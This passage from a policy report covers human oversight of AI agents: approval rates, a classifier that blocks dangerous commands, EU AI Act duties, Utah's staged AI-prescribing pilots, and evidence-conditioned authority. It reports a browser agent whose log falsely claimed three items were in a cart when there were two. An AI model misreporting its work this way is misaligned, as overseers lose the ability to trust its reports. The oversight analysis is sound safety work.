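Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, users and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. One user believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two. In the third study, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but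 their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

People may also give more thought to some kinds of request than others. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but reviewers can judge a whole piece of work from a plan, and they see plans much less often than permission requests.

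Anthropic responded by taking most of the approvals away from people. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, which still leaves 11 per cent, as the software blogger Willison points out. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

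The difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic designed the comparison and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this will help only if they read requests for those changes far more carefully than the testers read theirs.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

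Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. Makers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Makers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

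The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act has no scale of autonomy, so this phrase doesn't attach particular duties to particular levels, and someone has to judge what is proportionate. A system that only makes recommendations can still need close oversight. If the meta-analysis is right, this is the level at which people start to become less able to supervise. A bank employee who has to approve hundreds of credit recommendations in a day also has the clerk's problem.

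Article 14 also lists five things that a system's design must enable its supervisors to do. According to the Dutch website SAIG, the organisation using the system must then assign competent, trained people to supervise it.

| What the supervisor must be able to do | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Whether the supervisor can explain them and spot a simulated fault |
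| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much | Whether training covers it, and whether the supervisor catches planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Whether the supervisor reads sample outputs correctly |
| Decide not to use the output, or override it | Whether the control works, and whether the supervisor has the time and authority to use it |
| Intervene or stop the system | Whether the stop button works and the supervisor can reach it in time |

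The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit. For AI inside regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

That leaves time to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist would pass the clerk with 1,200 requests, who has training, authority, a clear screen and a "reject" button, without testing whether the clerk's oversight works.

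### Can a rule require effective supervision?

A rule can require more than a person's presence. The simplest addition would be to make the owner state how many decisions each supervisor gets in a day and how long a proper check takes. An inspector could then reject any arrangement in which the checks would take longer than the supervisor's working day, without needing to know how attention works. The owner might understate the time per check, so the inspector should compare it with the time that supervisors need to find errors in a trial.

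The rule can also set a pass mark for catching planted errors, but a small test gives only weak evidence. A clerk who catches all of 20 planted errors might still have a true catch rate as low as 86 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The clerk would have to catch 59 in a row to support a claim of at least 95 per cent. The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, or the clerk will score better on the test than in real work. A company that keeps planting errors after the test may get better supervision as well as better records, because its staff have a reason to expect errors.

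Tests that use planted errors suit payments and credit decisions, where errors are easy to imitate and safe to plant. Reactor operators can practise rare faults in a simulator, and already have to pass an operating test to get a licence. Car drivers are the hardest case, because a maker can't safely plant steering faults on a motorway and has no control over who buys the car or how tired they are. A rule for cars can require eye tracking and quick warnings, but these are better evidence that a driver is present than that the driver is supervising effectively.

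If supervisors fail the test, or nobody can run one, their approval shouldn't count as a safeguard under the rule. The owner would then have to show that spending caps, automatic blocks or delays that leave time to undo a mistake keep the system acceptably safe even if the supervisor approves everything.

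## When should a system move up or down a level?

A supervisor who catches every planted error this year may miss some next year, and the system will probably have changed too. Regulators can fix a system's level when they approve it, as EASA does. They can also raise it in stages as evidence builds up, or let it change while the system is running.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is raising one system's level in stages. As Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the state has allowed the company Nolla Health to use AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by physicians. An adult with mild or moderate acne uploads photographs and health information, and the AI picks from an approved list of topical treatments. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

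The table compares the stages in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with those in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | News report | State's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
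| 2 | The AI issues prescriptions to 500 patients, and a physician reviews them daily afterwards | Physicians review prescriptions weekly afterwards |
| 3 | A physician reviews a weekly sample | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions monthly, and review every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement immediately |

Some accounts end the second stage at the 500th patient. Nolla's chief medical adviser, quoted in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, says it covers roughly the 500 patients after the first 100, which would end it near the 600th.

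More importantly, the news reports describe stages that depend on the number of patients, whereas the state requires results for the company to move on. Before the AI can issue prescriptions without prior approval, physicians must have agreed with it at least 95 per cent of the time, and it must not have missed any "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks the AI from treating someone, for example because they are pregnant or under 18. A hundred patients can't supply hundreds of cases unless repeat prescriptions count, so the first stage may last longer than the news reports suggest.

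The AI's authority changes only once, at the end of the first stage, when it stops needing consent before it acts and instead reports afterwards. The third stage loosens supervision but gives the AI no new authority. The state therefore has to make its biggest decision at the end of the first stage, when it has the least evidence from real patients.

Utah has already had to adjust a similar pilot, in which AI from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has physicians review renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients and after they are issued for the next 1,000, then check 5 to 10 per cent each month. The first 250 could have included 240 renewals of blood pressure tablets and only ten of asthma inhalers. The state has since changed the rule so that each group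 of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the state must still approve the move. This is a sensible use of action classes, because a good record on one drug is weak evidence about another.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous." That description is fair, though continuous review is only worth keeping if the reviewers catch errors. The objection is strongest where patients can't notice a mistake themselves, because an error outside the reviewed sample may then never be found.

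### What does a clean record show?

Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* prescriptions in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit is the error rate at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, or 3 per cent for 100 prescriptions.

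| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 prescriptions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A hundred prescriptions without an error are good evidence that an AI does not get one in ten wrong, but an AI that gets one in fifty wrong would still have a 13 per cent chance of achieving the same result. Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If one prescription in 1,000 causes a serious reaction, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 100 cases and a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 500.

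Even these limits are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Five prescriptions for the same patient are closer to one case than to five, since the AI is likely to repeat whatever it got right or wrong the first time. If the 500 cases came from 100 patients, the true limit could be closer to 3 per cent than to 0.6 per cent.

The calculation also holds only if conditions stay the same. Nolla's adviser hopes to offer the service to people aged 13 and over, but 500 clean cases among adults would be weak evidence of how well the AI treats teenagers.

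The limits also hold only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the limits double, to 6 per cent after 100 cases and 1.2 per cent after 500. Two physicians who each independently catch half the errors would together catch three-quarters, which lowers the limit after 100 cases to 4 per cent.

Nolla's record is unlikely to be clean. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases, which leaves room for up to 20 disagreements in 500. Not all of these are necessarily errors. In early data from the Doctronic pilot, the State of Utah found that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring about the AI, but it also makes agreement an imprecise measure of whether a prescription was right.

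The state's 95 per cent threshold is therefore a fairly loose test when the numbers are small. An AI with five disagreements in 100 cases would pass, although its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 per cent. The requirement for no missed hard stops is much stricter, but it tests the AI only on patients who should have triggered one. If 200 patients included ten such cases and the AI stopped all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The company could get better evidence by also submitting test cases that should be blocked, which would put no patients at risk.

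KSL reports that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Those cases may well provide better evidence about the AI's choice of treatment than the first 100 patients do. The live patients provide evidence about whether people upload usable photographs, answer the questions honestly and report side effects.

### Levels that change by the minute

Reactor designers have considered systems whose level changes far more often. In *Adaptive Automation*, a research letter for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) define the term as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor task performance or a high workload. This is meant to help operators when they need it and otherwise leave them enough work to stay alert and keep their skills.

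Suppose an operator is controlling the water pumps by hand during a reactor startup. When more than 12 alarms are unanswered, the automation takes over the pumps, and it hands them back when the alarms have cleared. The operator could order the same changes. The choice between consent and exception also applies to changes of level, so the designer has to decide whether the automation asks before taking the pumps or takes them and announces it.

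Operators can lose track of who is in control when workload triggers a change of level, because the change comes when they have the least attention to spare. An operator who misses the announcement of a change may keep adjusting a pump that no longer responds, or may later assume that the automation is still controlling the pumps after it has handed them back. The second mistake is more dangerous because it leaves nobody controlling the water.

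If a single threshold of 12 waiting alarms determines who controls the pumps, control switches between the operator and the automation every few seconds when the count moves between 11 and 13. The designer can prevent this by having the automation take over above 12 alarms and return control only when the count falls below five and the operator has confirmed. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems work better when they follow the same etiquette as human crew members. For the pumps, that might mean announcing the change at a suitable moment and waiting for an acknowledgement.

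Overall, studies found that adaptive automation improved people's performance and their understanding of the automation. It also seemed to help them notice and recover from failures, though the research on this is limited. If that result holds up, adaptive automation could reduce the loss of skill and awareness that some experiments have found at high levels of automation.

However, regulators aren't well prepared to approve adaptive automation. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes compared the NRC's review guidance with what a reviewer would need. The guidance was adequate for checking how operators monitor an adaptive system and detect its failure, but not for reviewing the triggers and the configurations (the ways the system can divide the work).

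The number of possible configurations doubles with each function that can be either manual or automatic. Ten such functions allow 1,024 combinations, more than any crew could practise. A designer who allows only three named configurations has six possible changes between them to test.

In an emergency, the operator's workload rises, which is a reason to automate more, but the plant may be in a state that nobody tested the automation for, which is a reason to automate less. The automation should therefore take over a function only if the operator is overloaded and the plant is still within the conditions for which the designer has shown that the automation works.

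### Authority that depends on current evidence

Shajari includes a similar condition in Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, a scheme for AI agents. Shajari distinguishes capability from permission and adds that a permission should last only as long as the evidence for it. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling on its authority. Within that limit, the agent's permissions at any moment depend on which evidence is still valid.

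Evidence counts only if it is valid and applicable. A test report becomes invalid if, for example, it expires or someone finds a fault in the test. Even if the test was sound, the report stops being applicable when the agent's situation no longer matches the one in the test.

The steps below adapt Shajari's example of a trading agent, with invented figures.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The owner allows the agent to trade up to 1 million euros a day without approval |
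| 2 | A test report supports this, but only for days on which prices move by less than 3% |
| 3 | Prices fall by 6%, so the report is still valid but no longer applicable |
| 4 | Nothing now supports the claim that the agent trades safely without approval |
| 5 | The owner's policy for this case requires a person to approve each order |
| 6 | The market calms, the report applies again, and the agent can recover its earlier authority |

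The policy could instead have lowered the agent's trading limit or allowed it only to recommend trades.

An agent's authority can change between the approval of an order and its execution, for example if the market falls while the order is in a queue. Shajari's scheme numbers each state of the agent's authority and stamps that number, called an epoch, on every authorisation. If the order carries epoch 41 and the agent's authority has since moved to epoch 42, the gateway that sends orders to the broker rejects it, and the agent has to seek authorisation again under the current rules. This works only if the gateway checks the number at the last moment before the order takes effect, and the scheme can't reverse a trade that has already gone through.

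The scheme also covers learning agents: one that rewrites its own instructions or acquires a new skill doesn't automatically keep its earlier authority. Some changes need no response, so the software checks which evidence supports each permission and reassesses only the permissions affected by the change.

Shajari tested the software in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The scenarios covered refusing actions by default, reducing and restoring authority, leaving authority alone when a change was irrelevant, and rejecting outdated orders. The tests are evidence that the mechanism can be built in one field but, as Shajari acknowledges, they provide no evidence that it prevents harmful behaviour.

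The map of evidence is probably the weakest part, because the software can only respond to assumptions that somebody wrote down. If the trading tests also relied on a complete price feed and nobody recorded this, the agent will keep its authority when half the feed disappears.

### What should force a move down?

A rule can specify in advance which events lower a system's level, so that nobody has to argue about it when one occurs. The table lists five such events for the payments agent that releases up to 5,000 euros on its own and reports afterwards.

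| Event | Why the old evidence is no longer enough | The agent's right for now | What could restore the old right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | The company tested a different model | Pay by consent | A rerun of the old tests, then a series of correct payments |
| New tool | Nobody has tested the tool together with the agent's other rights | Use the new tool by consent | Tests of the combinations |
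| New conditions, such as invoices in dollars | The tests covered only euros | Pay dollar invoices by consent | Enough correct dollar payments |
| Incident, such as a duplicate payment | The cause is unknown and may recur | Propose payments only | A fix for the cause and a test of the fix |
| Loss of the supervisor | Nobody is reading the reports | Pay by consent, so payments wait | A supervisor who has read the backlog |

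Model updates cause the most difficulty in practice because they are so frequent. Strictly, each one resets *n* to zero. If a prescribing service treats 200 patients a month and changes its model monthly, no version will accumulate more than 200 cases, which gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent at best. Rerunning thousands of stored cases on each new version would help, though someone has to decide which changes are small enough for that to be sufficient.

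A single error in 500 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate only from 0.6 to about 0.95 per cent. The better reason to move a system down a level after an error is that software may repeat the same mistake in every similar case until someone understands it, as Knight Capital's router did.

Utah requires a company to report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI can then no longer prescribe alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The move down is immediate, but moving up requires an application and the state's approval. Moving up should be harder, because an unjustified move up can harm patients, while an unnecessary move down wastes time and money.

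The rule gives companies a reason not to report events, since a report stops the part of the service that saves them money. Utah partly addresses this by having independent auditors examine the AI's decision logs and by taking complaints directly from patients.

Moving a system down a level also requires enough people to take on the extra work. If physicians have been checking 10 per cent of prescriptions, a return to full review immediately means ten times as many checks. A company without spare physicians has to suspend the service or rush the reviews. Suspending the service is acceptable for acne because treatment can wait.

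Other systems, such as the vent valve's controller or a car on a motorway, can't wait for a person. The rule should therefore state the fallback for each move down, and the owner should test each fallback before the system goes into use.

### The case for a fixed level

With a fixed level, supervisors always know their duties and can train for one division of work. Investigators don't have to reconstruct who had control at the time of an accident, and the maker has to prove the safety of only one arrangement. These are strong reasons to fix the level of a cockpit system, where a misunderstanding about control can kill people within seconds.

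If a regulator fixes a system's level of autonomy, nobody can adjust it as new evidence comes in. People go on approving the actions of a system set at a low level long after their approval has stopped being useful, and a system set at a high level keeps its authority even when the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

A regulator can get most of the benefits of both fixed and changeable levels by setting the highest level at approval, and with it a short list of lower levels that the maker has also tested. The system could move down to one of these automatically but back up only with a named person's approval. This would suit payments and prescriptions, where a delay usually does little harm. For a reactor or an aircraft, the maker would also have to show that the crew can follow each change while dealing with whatever caused it.
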